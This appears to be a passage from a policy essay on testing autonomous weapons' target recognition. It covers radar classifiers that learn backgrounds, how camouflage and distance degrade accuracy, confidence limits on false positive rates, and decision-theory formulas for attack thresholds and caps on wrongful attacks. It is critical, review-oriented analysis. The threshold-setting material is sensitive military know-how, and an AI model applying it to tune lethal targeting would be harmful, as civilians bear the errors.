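Recognition software learns whatever separates the categories in its training images, which may be something other than the vehicle. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested this on synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which can be taken at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years, researchers have mostly compared such software on MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles. A modern neural network identified the vehicle correctly in 99.1 per cent of MSTAR test images.

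Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained and tested the network on the strip of ground around the edge. It still identified the right vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, when guessing would score 10 per cent. The images of each vehicle share features of the ground, so a network can score well without learning much about vehicles. Researchers have warned about this flaw since 2004. Recent software still scores very high on MSTAR, and *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review, suggests that the classic datasets leave little room for higher scores.

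A newer dataset allows a harder test. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. In one of its standard tests, software learns from images taken on sandstone and bare soil, then has to recognise vehicles at a factory, in a city and in woodland. Shaya trained separate networks on whole images, on the background alone and on the vehicle alone:

| What the network could see | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
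|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In the new scenes, the network was more accurate without the background, so the background was causing errors. A larger model already trained on about 180,000 radar images did not solve the problem. It was 16.8 per cent accurate on whole images in new scenes.

The 22.8 per cent accuracy doesn't mean that a weapon would attack the wrong thing 77 per cent of the time, because the network had to choose among 40 types, and confusing one model of lorry with another might not affect whether an attack is lawful. But testing the network only in the training scenes would have shown 96.8 per cent accuracy and missed the steep drop in other scenes.

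Viewing angle has a similar effect. Shaya trained networks on images taken at certain downward angles and tested them at others. Networks trained at a single angle were 83 to 89 per cent accurate at that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help.

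The fuel-truck drone's second look, from a lower angle, raised the score above the threshold. But if its makers had few training images from that angle, the second score might be less trustworthy than the first. A reviewer therefore needs test results from the angles the drone will use for both looks.

Systems that armed forces already use show signs of the same weakness. In 2026 ARI, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, described a case from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite images. Maven's image recognition had been trained mainly on images from Afghanistan and was of little use over Ukraine when Russia invaded, so the programme added images of Ukraine to the training data. ARI takes the story from a podcast and gives no error rates, but the account fits the pattern Shaya measured.

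### Camouflage, weather and distance

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research institute that works on defence, measured the effect of camouflage in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 kinds of military vehicle without camouflage. They scored it by average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that rises when the software finds more of the objects, makes fewer false reports and locates each object more exactly. The detector scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on 303 real photographs of camouflaged ones.

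Branches and netting lowered the score the most because they break up a vehicle's outline. The team then used image-editing software to add artificial camouflage to some of the training photographs, which raised the score to 69.9, recovering less than half of the loss.

These were mostly close-up photographs from the ground, and every vehicle in them was military. Many of the mistakes must have involved confusing, say, a tank with a howitzer, and an enemy may lawfully attack either. The study therefore shows how camouflage affects recognition but gives no false positive rate for civilian vehicles. Training on camouflage might raise that rate, because the artificial netting included tarpaulins and sacking, which civilians also put over their loads. Software that learned to treat covered loads as a sign of a military vehicle would make the same kind of mistake as the networks that relied on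 the ground. Testers could check for this by including covered civilian lorries in their tests.

Distance makes recognition harder still. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of freely available detection software on 3,316 frames from 80 videos. TNO's partners had recorded the videos at military sites in France and Norway, partly in snow and rain, and none of the software had been trained on them. The best version reached an average precision of 29.3. For small objects filmed from the air, no version reached 10 on a stricter form of the measure. An object counted as small if it covered at most 32 by 32 pixels, as a truck easily could when seen from a high-flying drone.

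Low scores on this measure can overstate the problem. Sometimes the software found a tank but drew a box that left out the gun barrel, which lowered the score even though the omission would matter little to a soldier. The researchers also conclude that training on military images is still necessary, so a purpose-built system should do better. But the test was easier than a weapon's task in one important way, because it put civilian and military vehicles in a single category and software could score well without telling them apart.

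Average precision is a poor guide for a legal reviewer because it combines missed targets and false positives over a range of thresholds, whereas a weapon operates at one threshold and the two errors harm different people. The probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm are more useful here. Earlier researchers reported those two measures, but accuracy and average precision have become the usual ones in recent years, according to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*.

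Bad weather, damage and distance all remove detail. Often this lowers the score of a real target, and testers will see more missed targets. It is more dangerous to lose the detail that marks a vehicle as civilian. *Quantum-Tunnelling Oscillators for Cognitive Modelling and Neural Computation* (2026) describes experiments in which two kinds of neural network mistook a fire engine for a military vehicle, and notes that this can happen when the ladder, siren or markings are unclear. The dataset was too small for firm conclusions, but the mechanism is plausible. Mud over a dairy's name on a truck, or the loss of a fire engine's ladder in a crash, could have the same effect. When such details are lost, the false positive rate rises, and testers will notice only if they report it separately for each condition.

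### Objects absent from the training data

No training set covers everything that civilians own. A standard classifier divides its confidence among the categories it was trained on, which may not include "none of these". If those categories are tanks, lorries and cars, it has to divide its confidence among the three even when the object is a combine harvester.

A common safeguard is to reject any object with a low score. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey of methods for dealing with unfamiliar inputs, notes that this assumes unfamiliar objects will score low. If the harvester resembles a tank in the features the software uses, it may score 0.95, in which case raising the attack threshold from 0.90 to 0.94 would not prevent an attack.

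Adding training images for only some vehicle types can make a network worse at recognising the others. In another of Shaya's experiments, most vehicle types had training images from the angle used in the test, but a few had images only from an angle 45 degrees away. The network recognised those few types 9.0 per cent of the time, compared with 22.4 per cent when no type had images from the test angle. It misidentified most of their images as types that did have training images from that angle. A weapon's developers might cause this problem by adding many images of enemy tanks from above but none of the local tractors.

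Ordinary test results do not show this problem, because testers usually draw their images from the same categories as the training images. To detect it, testers have to include objects that the developers deliberately left out of training. *GHOST* (2025), a paper on recognising unfamiliar objects, uses a measure that would suit a weapons review. It sets the threshold so that the software keeps 95 per cent of its normal accuracy on familiar objects, then counts how many unfamiliar ones the software wrongly accepts.

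### How many trials are enough

If testers show a weapon 3,000 civilian vehicles and it mistakes none of them for a target, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that its false positive rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through 3,000 trials without an error would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. A higher rate would make that even less likely.

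Kerekes (2008), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve Confidence Intervals and Regions*, gives the general method for putting confidence limits on error rates, and complains that researchers on target detection nearly always present their error rates as exact, though they are often estimates from small samples. If a test produces no false positives, the upper confidence limit on the false positive rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. It therefore takes about 300 trials without a false positive to support a rate below 1 in 100, and about 30,000 to support a rate below 1 in 10,000. A single false positive in 3,000 trials would raise the limit from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630.

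Even a weapon that wrongly attacks only 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles may not be accurate enough. In a town with 10 armoured vehicles and 10,000 civilian ones, it would attack about 10 civilian vehicles and at most 10 armoured ones. A perfect record over 3,000 trials cannot rule out an error rate this high, so half the weapon's attacks in that town could still be wrong.

The formula also assumes, as Kerekes states, that the trials are independent and that each has the same chance of error. Repeated images of similar scenes are not independent. A hundred video frames of one parked bus show the same bus in the same light, against the same background and from nearly the same angle. If the software is right about the first frame, it will probably be right about the other 99, so those frames add very little evidence.

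*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a general-purpose image model, without any special training, named the kind of military vehicle in 289 images cut from three public videos from Ukraine. It was right 81 per cent of the time in the first video, 45 per cent in the second and 88 per cent in the third, which the researchers link to the quality of the footage. Because images from the same video share similar conditions, the test is closer to three trials than to 289. Someone who had only the first and third videos would have reported more than 80 per cent and missed the conditions in which the model was usually wrong.

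The same reasoning applies to the 3,000 civilian vehicles. Suppose the 3,000 images came from 30 scenes, with 100 images each. If all the images from a scene always gave the same result, the test would amount to 30 trials, and 30 trials without a false positive cannot rule out a false positive rate of nearly 1 in 10. Results within real scenes vary more than that. If the correlation between images from the same scene is 0.5, a standard formula for clustered samples reduces the 3,000 images to the equivalent of about 59 independent ones, which is only enough to show that the rate is below about 1 in 20.

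Splitting similar images between training and testing can also make a test unreliable, because the software is then tested on near-copies of its training images. This is why Shaya refused to re-divide the radar images at random.

Test results also apply only to the version of the software tested. An update can change the error rates, and so can learning after activation, which Trumbull lists as a further source of uncertainty. Tests with unaltered vehicles do not measure how often the weapon will err when an enemy tries to deceive its sensors.

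### Whether reliability depends on the user

Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, argues that it makes no sense to ask how reliable a weapon is without naming the task and the user. Even how often a rifle jams depends on whether it is used in a forest or a sandy desert, and a trained marine who clears sand from the rifle will have fewer jams than a beginner. Wood adds that reliability also requires predictability, and that people who know a system well can predict it better.

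Wood's example of the anti-radiation missile is more relevant to target identification. The missile flies towards the strongest radio source in its field of view and generally cannot distinguish military sources from civilian ones. If someone fires it where both are present and it destroys a civilian transmitter, it has behaved as it always does. Wood says such missiles "predictably misbehave" and blames the people who used them there. He concludes that test figures are unlikely to support a blanket judgement on autonomous weapons.

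There is strong evidence that a system's error rate depends on where it is used, so a reported rate means little unless the tester says where it applies. Trumbull's drone would be wrong in 1 per cent of its attacks in one place and 91 per cent in another, and Shaya's network lost most of its accuracy when the scenery changed.

The part about users is harder to transfer from rifles to autonomous weapons. A marine can see the sand and feel the rifle jam. The person who launches the drone may see neither the bus nor its score before the strike, so they can only use their skill to decide whether to launch and with what settings. To do that well, they have to know beforehand where the software will fail. This is easy with the missile, because its rule fits into one sentence. But nobody can write down the rule that an image classifier has learned, and it took experiments with blanked-out vehicles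 to show how much a high score could depend on the ground.

Wood replies that opaque things can still be reliable, and gives combat dogs as an example. This is fair, but a handler relies on a dog after watching it in many situations like the one ahead. The equivalent for software is testing in conditions like those of the mission, which produces the figures that Wood thinks provide only limited information.

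Experienced organisations also make mistakes with automated weapons. ARI describes two friendly-fire incidents involving the Patriot air-defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. After a Patriot unit shot down a friendly Tornado jet, the US Army had crews keep their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire until a person took a deliberate step. An officer later ordered launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare. This automatically started an engagement, and Patriot hit a second friendly aircraft. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

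Wood could reasonably say this supports him, since the result depended on what one user knew. But it also means a reviewer cannot assume that users will be competent. The people who will operate the weapon should take part in the tests under realistic time pressure, and the testers should count the operators' mistakes as well as the software's.

### Figures to demand before approval

Many of these figures require tests that the developer has to plan in advance, so a reviewer should ask for them early.

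- The detection rate and false positive rate at the attack threshold that the weapon will use, with a separate false positive rate for each common kind of civilian object. *GHOST* notes that few researchers check how accuracy varies between categories, and an average over all civilian vehicles could easily hide a 10 per cent error rate for school buses.
- The upper 95 per cent confidence limit for each false positive rate, along with the number of different vehicles, places and days in the test. The number of images is not enough.
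- A low and a high estimate of the base rate for the area and hours of the mission, and the share of wrong attacks that follows from each. Cazares describes an economical way to do this: test with equal numbers of targets and non-targets, then recalculate for the mix expected in the field.
- The expected number of false positives per hour or per square kilometre. Cazares recommends such a rate for systems that scan continuously, because there is no natural way to count all the times they correctly report nothing.
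- A comparison of scores with actual frequencies near the attack threshold, adjusted for the expected base rate.
- Separate results for bad weather, camouflage, damage, each viewing angle and at least one place that supplied no training images. The worst of these results matters more than the average.
- The false positive rate for objects that the developers left out of the training data.
- The software's accuracy when it can see only the background and when it can see only the vehicle, as well as the gap between the viewing angles in training and in use. Shaya recommends publishing all of these next to any accuracy figure.
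- The results that the intended operators achieved with the weapon, and the exact version of the software they used.

Some developers will not have all of this information. A reviewer most needs the false positive rates for civilian objects common in the area and an estimate of how many of those objects the weapon will meet. Without these figures, nobody can calculate what share of attacks will be wrong, even if the weapon recognises 99 per cent of its targets.

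## Setting how certain the weapon must be before it attacks

Once a reviewer knows how often the drone will attack civilian tankers, someone has to decide whether that is too often. The answer depends on how much worse it is to destroy a milk tanker than to let a military fuel truck through. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, has a formula that turns this comparison into a threshold for how certain the drone must be before it attacks. The formula is simple, but choosing the numbers to put into it is much harder.

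### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that a vehicle is a lawful target, B the cost of a missed target and C the cost of a wrongful attack. Cost here means anything bad that follows, including deaths. If the drone attacks, there is a 1 − p chance that the attack is wrongful, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. If it lets the vehicle go, the expected cost is p × B. Attacking has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × C is less than p × B, which rearranges to:

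p > C ÷ (B + C)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B. If the two errors are equally bad, the drone should attack anything more likely than not to be a lawful target. The threshold is 0.90 if a wrongful attack is 9 times as bad as a missed target, and 0.99 if it is 99 times as bad.

Pauker and Kassirer published the same formula in 1975 for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) point out that the harm from each kind of error is the difference between the results of the wrong action and the right one. So B is how much worse it is to leave a real target alone than to attack it. If an attack on a real fuel truck would also kill the family in the car behind, their deaths reduce B. If the expected harm to bystanders outweighs the value of destroying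 the truck, B is negative, and the drone should not attack however certain the identification is.

Doctors can rarely put figures on the harm each mistake would do, so Nixon and colleagues also use the formula to work backwards from the probability. If a patient has a 20 per cent chance of being ill, treatment makes sense only if failing to treat a sick person is at least four times as bad as treating a healthy one. Likewise, if a vehicle has a 20 per cent chance of being a rocket launcher, attacking it makes sense only if letting a launcher go is at least four times as bad as destroying a civilian vehicle. Officers and lawyers can debate whether it is that much worse without putting a figure on either outcome.

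### From a probability to a setting

The formula needs the true probability for this vehicle on this road, and the drone only has a confidence score. A reviewer can get round this by comparing the total cost of each possible setting, using the error rates from testing. For the drone in the invented example, if B is 1 and the road carries 100 military trucks and 100 civilian tankers, the totals are:

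| Setting | Military trucks missed | Civilian tankers attacked | Total cost if C = 1 | Total cost if C = 5 | Total cost if C = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.70 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 110 | 410 |
| Threshold of 0.90 | 40 | 4 | 44 | 60 | 120 |
| Never attack | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The best threshold is 0.70 if the two errors are equally bad and 0.90 if a wrongful attack is 5 times as bad. If it is 20 times as bad, the commander should not launch the drone. A threshold of 0.90 is better than not launching only if C is less than 15 times B. On the road with 5 military trucks and 100 civilian tankers, it is better only if C is less than three quarters of B. Anyone who thinks destroying a civilian tanker is at least as bad as missing a military truck should not use the drone there.

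Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, reached a similar result for air defence. He combined four imperfect ways of telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones, including visual sightings and an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer. He used invented error rates and costs, and the costs implied an attack threshold of 0.90. When 90 per cent of aircraft were friendly, the lowest-cost policy correctly identified about 13 per cent of hostile aircraft and misidentified about 0.06 per cent of friendly aircraft as hostile. When 99 per cent were friendly, the lowest-cost policy was never to attack.

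Ralston notes that the share of friendly aircraft could reach 99 per cent after several days of a successful air campaign. The odds that a given aircraft is hostile would then start at 1 to 99. If all four sources point to a hostile aircraft, that combination is 270 times as likely to come from a hostile aircraft as from a friendly one. This raises the odds to only about 2.7 to 1, or a 73 per cent probability that the aircraft is hostile.

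### Adding the option to defer

The basic rule allows only two choices, but the drone can also look again or ask someone. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) traces the standard rule for this to a 1970 paper by Chow. Suppose deferring costs d. Attacking is cheaper than deferring when (1 − p) × C is less than d, and letting the vehicle go is cheaper when p × B is less than d. The weapon should therefore:

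- attack if p is above 1 − d/C
- let the vehicle go if p is below d/B
- defer if p is in between.

With B = 1, C = 99 and d = 0.5, the drone should let go of anything below 0.5, attack anything above about 0.995 and defer in between. Four vehicles show how this works:

| Probability of a lawful target | Expected cost of attacking | Expected cost of letting go | Cost of deferring | Cheapest choice |
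|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 69.3 | 0.30 | 0.5 | Let go |
| 0.83 | 16.8 | 0.83 | 0.5 | Defer |
| 0.992 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.5 | Defer |
| 0.998 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.5 | Attack |

Under the basic rule, with its threshold of 0.99, the drone would attack the third vehicle. If it can take a second look at a penalty of d = 0.5, it should do that instead. The smaller the penalty, the more certain the drone must be to attack without a second look. At d = 0.1, the attack threshold rises to about 0.999. If d is greater than 0.99, a second look is never worthwhile, and the single threshold of 0.99 applies again.

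The loss from deferring, d, includes the fuel for another circle and the chance that the target escapes. The second look may also be wrong, so d has to include the errors that remain after it. Doctors face the same problem with imperfect tests. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two thresholds, one for ruling out the disease and one for starting treatment, with a test for patients in between. Both thresholds depend on how accurate the test is. A drone that circles at the same height in the same fog learns very little, so its makers should not set d low for that second look.

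Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. It reports that thresholds chosen from measured error rates, as in the drone's cost table, have done better on real data. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) adds that the software needs only to determine which side of a threshold the probability falls on. If the threshold is 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

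This helps much less at a threshold of 0.995. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 99.5 per cent of the vehicles above some score are lawful targets, testers would have to sample independent vehicles in the mix expected on the road and find about 600 above that score, all of them lawful targets. Without a test of that size, a developer has no sound basis for claiming such a threshold.

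### Capping wrongful attacks

Many target recognition researchers prefer not to assign a number to the harm of a wrongful attack. Laine (2005), in *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option*, developed a method that doesn't need such numbers, and *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion* (2008) explains that the harm of confusing friendly and hostile objects is hard to quantify. Decision-makers instead set limits, such as a maximum error rate, and engineers look for the best performance within them.

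*Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005), a study from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, models the effect of such a limit. Its hypothetical munition flies over an area once and destroys itself attacking the first object it identifies as a target. The area contains one real target and a random number of other objects, 25 on average. With the best fixed threshold and no limit, the munition has a 53.5 per cent chance of attacking the target and a 31.8 per cent chance of attacking something else. Otherwise, it attacks nothing.

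The researchers then capped the chance of a wrongful attack at 20 per cent. The highest possible chance of attacking the target fell only to 48.3 per cent. In 100 flights, the cap would prevent about 12 wrongful attacks and about 5 correct ones.

The cap seems to achieve a lot for what it gives up, partly because the uncapped setting is so permissive. The uncapped setting is best only for someone who wants to hit the target and whose sole objection to wrongful attacks is that each one wastes a munition, which amounts to setting C at zero.

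The 20 per cent cap isn't strict either. The study's formulas show that tightening the cap further from around this point would prevent about one wrongful attack for each correct attack lost. A commander who chose 20 per cent on these grounds would be treating a wrongful attack as about as bad as a missed target. If a wrongful attack is treated as 99 times as bad, the commander should not launch this munition over this area at all. With a fixed threshold, even the strictest setting in the model leaves about one attack in five wrongful, because other objects far outnumber targets.

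A cap therefore involves weighing the harm of a wrongful attack against the value of the target, even if nobody says so. It can also remove the incentive to improve a munition, since one with a 19 per cent chance of a wrongful attack meets the cap just as one with a 2 per cent chance does. But a cap is easier to write into an order, and testers can check it without knowing how valuable the target is. Militaries should sensibly use both methods, choosing a setting by weighing harm against value and rejecting any setting that exceeds the cap.

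A cap can also make a weapon nearly useless. In another of the study's scenarios, the munition starts from the target's estimated position and spirals outward. Without a cap, it has a 61.5 per cent chance of attacking the target. With a 20 per cent cap and a fixed threshold, the chance falls to 5.7 per cent, because the munition keeps searching far beyond where the target is likely to be and meets hundreds of other objects. It did much better under the same cap when it could stop searching sooner. If a cap ruins a weapon's performance, a planner should try a smaller search area before asking for a looser cap.

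Kish's dissertation on the same problem, *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles* (2005), counts civilian objects, decoys and military objects of little value together as "false targets", so the 31.8 per cent is the chance of attacking any of these. Hitting a decoy wastes a munition, but hitting a school bus, Kish's example of why the research matters, kills children. A reviewer should therefore insist on a separate cap on the chance of attacking civilian objects.

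### One object, one flight, one campaign

At the uncapped setting, the munition mistakes only about 2.5 per cent of the other objects for a target, but it has a 31.8 per cent chance of making a wrongful attack. The first figure makes the same weapon sound far better than the second does.

If the munition could fly the whole path without being used up, it would make 25 × 0.0254 = 0.64 mistakes on average, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − e^(−0.64), or about 47 per cent. In roughly 15 of every 100 flights, however, it attacks the real target before it reaches an object it would have mistaken for the target. About 32 flights in 100 therefore end in a wrongful attack.

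The risk grows again when a force launches many munitions. These figures assume that each munition searches a separate area like the one in the study, and that their errors are independent:

| | No cap | 20 per cent cap |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of mistaking one other object for a target | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Chance of a wrongful attack in one flight | 31.8% | 20% |
| Chance of at least one wrongful attack in 10 flights | 98% | 89% |
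| Wrongful attacks expected in 100 flights | 32 | 20 |
| Attacks on the real target expected in 100 flights | 54 | 48 |

A limit means little unless it is clear which of these it covers. Suppose a government wants no more than a 20 per cent chance of any wrongful attack in a campaign of 100 flights. The risk on each flight could then be no more than about 0.22 per cent, and the munition could mistake no more than about 1 object in 11,000 for a target. With the study's sensor, a munition set that strictly would attack its target in fewer than 1 flight in 100, so the campaign would probably destroy about one target.

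Errors are unlikely to be independent, because every munition of the same type runs the same software. If that software mistakes a local make of water tanker for a missile launcher, every munition that detects one may attack it. Wrongful attacks would then come in clusters, with none for weeks and then several in a day, even if the average error rate were the same as with independent errors. After the first confirmed wrongful attack, the commander should suspend use of all munitions running that software until someone has found the cause.

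### Why the threshold can fall as fuel runs out

Kish and colleagues also let the munition change its threshold during the flight. With no cap, the best policy was for the munition to become steadily less selective and, at the end, attack anything it encountered. They call this a "go for broke" tactic.

The reason is that a munition with one warhead gives up the rest of its search when it attacks. Let V be the value of keeping the warhead for the rest of the flight. The basic rule then becomes:

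p > (C + V) ÷ (B + C)

Early in the flight, V is high because the munition may still find a better match. By the end, an unused munition is worth nothing, so V falls to zero. If C is also zero, as in the uncapped policy, the threshold falls to zero too. If C is 99 times B, the threshold never falls below 0.99.

Letting a particular truck through usually does the same harm in the first minute as in the last, though a commander might say that a miss at that point is worse because it is the last chance to stop the fuel. Only the value of the munition has changed, which does not justify a bigger risk of hitting a milk tanker.

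A developer could produce this behaviour unintentionally. If engineers tune a weapon to attack as many targets as possible per flight, and count wrongful attacks only as wasted munitions, the tuning will favour a certainty threshold that drops near the end of the flight. A test that shows the weapon each object only once, at an arbitrary point in the flight, may miss this drop. The reviewer should ask whether remaining fuel, time or warheads affect the threshold, and have testers show the weapon the same objects early and late in simulated flights.

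Requiring a fixed threshold would reduce performance only slightly. When the target was equally likely to be anywhere in the area, a changing threshold did at most 3.4 per cent better than a fixed one, and under tighter caps the best threshold became almost constant.

### Who chooses the numbers

Researchers disagree about who should decide. Kish and colleagues leave the cap to "the designer or mission planner". Ralston leaves the costs to command authorities, who would consider factors such as what hostile aircraft carry and the political consequences of shooting down friendly ones. In *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, Farrell (2022) writes that rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may use force, determine how confident an identification must be.

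Setting B and C takes different kinds of knowledge. The mission's commander is usually the best judge of B, because the value of stopping a fuel truck depends on the battle. But a mistaken attack harms a civilian driver just as much when the commander is in a hurry. If one person sets both numbers under pressure to succeed, that person is likely to raise B and lower C over time.

A government or senior headquarters should therefore set C, or a minimum threshold, in advance and in writing. The commander could then adjust B within limits and could always require more certainty than the minimum. The developer should not set either number, because a weapon that attacks more targets is easier to sell. The developer must still supply honest error rates.

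Kish gives an example of how a commander and analysts might discuss the setting. The commander wants the chance of attacking a target to be above 50 per cent and the chance of attacking anything else to be below 30 per cent. The analysts find that no setting achieves both. They give the commander a graph of the best possible chance of attacking the target for each limit on the chance of attacking anything else. The graph covers vehicles with different numbers of warheads. *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic* (Rosario, 2007) gives the same kind of curve for a munition.

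Every armed force that uses such weapons should require this graph, because it shows what would be given up under each cap. But a commander who learns that 30 per cent can't be achieved may accept 40, which is another reason for someone else to control the outer limit.

Medical research offers some help with choosing the weights. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that researchers have tried several times to measure treatment thresholds but have not reached a consensus, and that the thresholds vary with the weight that individual doctors and patients give to each risk. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* tries to derive them by having people weigh the harms intuitively. A headquarters could do something similar by asking officers and lawyers how many military fuel trucks they would let through to spare one civilian tanker.

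Their answers may range from 20 to 2,000 without changing the decision. On the road with equal numbers of each vehicle, any answer above 15 means the drone should not fly with a threshold of 0.90. Analysts should report the range of answers that leads to each decision, so that people argue about the exact figure only where it would change what the weapon does.

A difference from medicine that is harder to deal with is that a patient bears the consequences of both errors and can take part in the decision. The driver of the milk tanker has no say, and someone else would probably suffer if the fuel got through.

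### Objections to putting lives in a formula

Some people object that any value for C would be arbitrary. Kim (2008) argues in *Combat Identification Modeling Using Robust Optimization Techniques* that costs are very subjective and depend on the decision-maker and the battlefield. He prefers to maximise accuracy, partly because the lowest cost in his simulations typically came at the point of highest accuracy. But if an accuracy figure counts every mistake equally, maximising it has the same effect as setting B equal to C. That choice is also subjective, and it is extreme when the mistakes include killing civilians.

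A deeper objection is that civilian deaths should not be weighed against fuel deliveries, and that writing down a number could make it easier to treat those deaths as an allowance to use up. This danger is real, especially with caps, because a commander told that 20 per cent is acceptable may stop looking for ways to reach 5 per cent. But every threshold short of certainty accepts some wrongful attacks. An armed force that sets the threshold at a true probability of 0.90 behaves as if a wrongful attack were 9 times as bad as a missed target, whether or not anyone has written that ratio down. Writing it down allows a lawyer or a parliament to challenge it.

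Replacing the formula with an absolute ban on killing innocent people is also difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses how such a ban should treat an action with only a tiny risk of killing an innocent person. If the ban forbids any risk, no one could ever attack. The usual alternative is a fixed limit, which forbids an attack when the chance that the victim is innocent exceeds, say, 5 per cent, however much good the attack might do.

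The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a problem for such limits. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. He may or may not be doing it on purpose, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Suppose there are two such skiers, each threatening a different group and each with a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. Shooting either one falls within the 5 per cent limit. If the two chances are independent, shooting both carries a 7.8 per cent chance of killing at least one innocent person, so the limit appears to permit each shot on its own but forbid taking both.

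Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (2008) that the ban protects individual people. Each skier is entitled not to face too high a risk of wrongful death, and nobody has a claim based on the sum of the risks. This is a good defence of a threshold for each vehicle, but a less convincing defence of ignoring the total. A headquarters that launches 100 munitions under the 20 per cent cap is choosing a policy that it can expect to result in about 20 wrongful attacks, even if nobody knows who the victims will be.

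*In Dubious Battle*, a paper on the ethics of killing under uncertainty, rejects the threshold approach and favours one based on decision theory, which is closer to the cost formula. But like the legal sliding scale, the formula can permit an attack on something that is probably civilian if the target is valuable enough, so it needs a fixed minimum level of certainty. That minimum has to come from law and morality because it can't be calculated from B and C.

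Finally, the formula relies on p, which can be badly wrong even when the calculation is correct. Farrell gives the example of a patient who sees two doctors. The first is 99 per cent sure of a migraine, the second is 99 per cent sure of an allergy, and each gives a 1 per cent chance of a stroke. If a computer combines the two opinions by the usual method and assumes that one of these three diagnoses must be right, it calculates a 100 per cent chance of a stroke, because that is the only diagnosis neither doctor ruled out. Farrell's preferred method assigns 99.99 per cent to the possibility that the patient has something else.

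A weapon that combines readings from two sensors could assign a high probability to a target that both sensors rate as unlikely. If one sensor suggests a bus, the other suggests a combine harvester, and both leave a slight chance of a missile launcher, the software could report a launcher with a probability close to 1. No attack threshold would prevent this error, so the weapon also needs to check whether its sensors strongly disagree, and should defer if they do.

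Farrell also warns about identifications that go out of date. Suppose a drone has correctly identified one truck as military and another as civilian, and the two then pass under a bridge together. If the drone can't tell which truck came out first, each has about a 0.5 probability of being the military one. If it keeps the old probability of 0.998 for the truck in front, that probability will meet any threshold in this section, and half the time the drone will attack the civilian truck.

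## Attacking in doubt or standing down: who bears the risk

The formula in the previous section needs one number for a missed target and another for a wrongful attack, but these errors harm different people. Whoever sets the threshold for attacking therefore also decides who is in danger when nobody knows what a vehicle is. If the drone destroys a milk tanker, the driver dies. If it lets a military fuel truck through, enemy tanks may use the fuel to reach the front and kill soldiers.

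### Why an attacker might accept doubt

Deaths that result from holding fire are easy to overlook. When a drone hits a milk tanker by mistake, there is a wreck, and the driver's family can say who was killed. But hardly anyone could trace a soldier's death back to a truck that a drone let through two days earlier. If policymakers count only the people killed in mistaken strikes, their weapons will hold fire too often.

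The law lets commanders consider the risk to their own soldiers, since it requires feasible checks and a reasonable conclusion rather than certainty. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) add in *Out of the Loop* that the law of armed conflict has never aimed to ensure a fair fight. States may look for weapons that endanger fewer of their own people.

Suppose 100 vehicles each have a true probability of 0.83 of being a military fuel truck. Attacking them all would destroy about 83 military trucks and 17 civilian ones. If each wrongful attack kills one civilian, holding fire leads to more deaths than attacking only if the 83 military trucks would go on to cause more than 17 deaths, or about one for every five trucks. That might be true the day before a tank assault, but probably not in a quiet week. A single rocket launcher about to fire at a town could easily kill 17 people.

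This count treats a soldier's life and a civilian's as equal, which is disputed. *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (Luban, 2011) discusses Frank Richards, a First World War soldier who had to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. Richards shouted a warning first so that any civilians could come out, even though Germans could have come out shooting. The philosopher Michael Walzer thinks Richards did no more than we should expect of a soldier.

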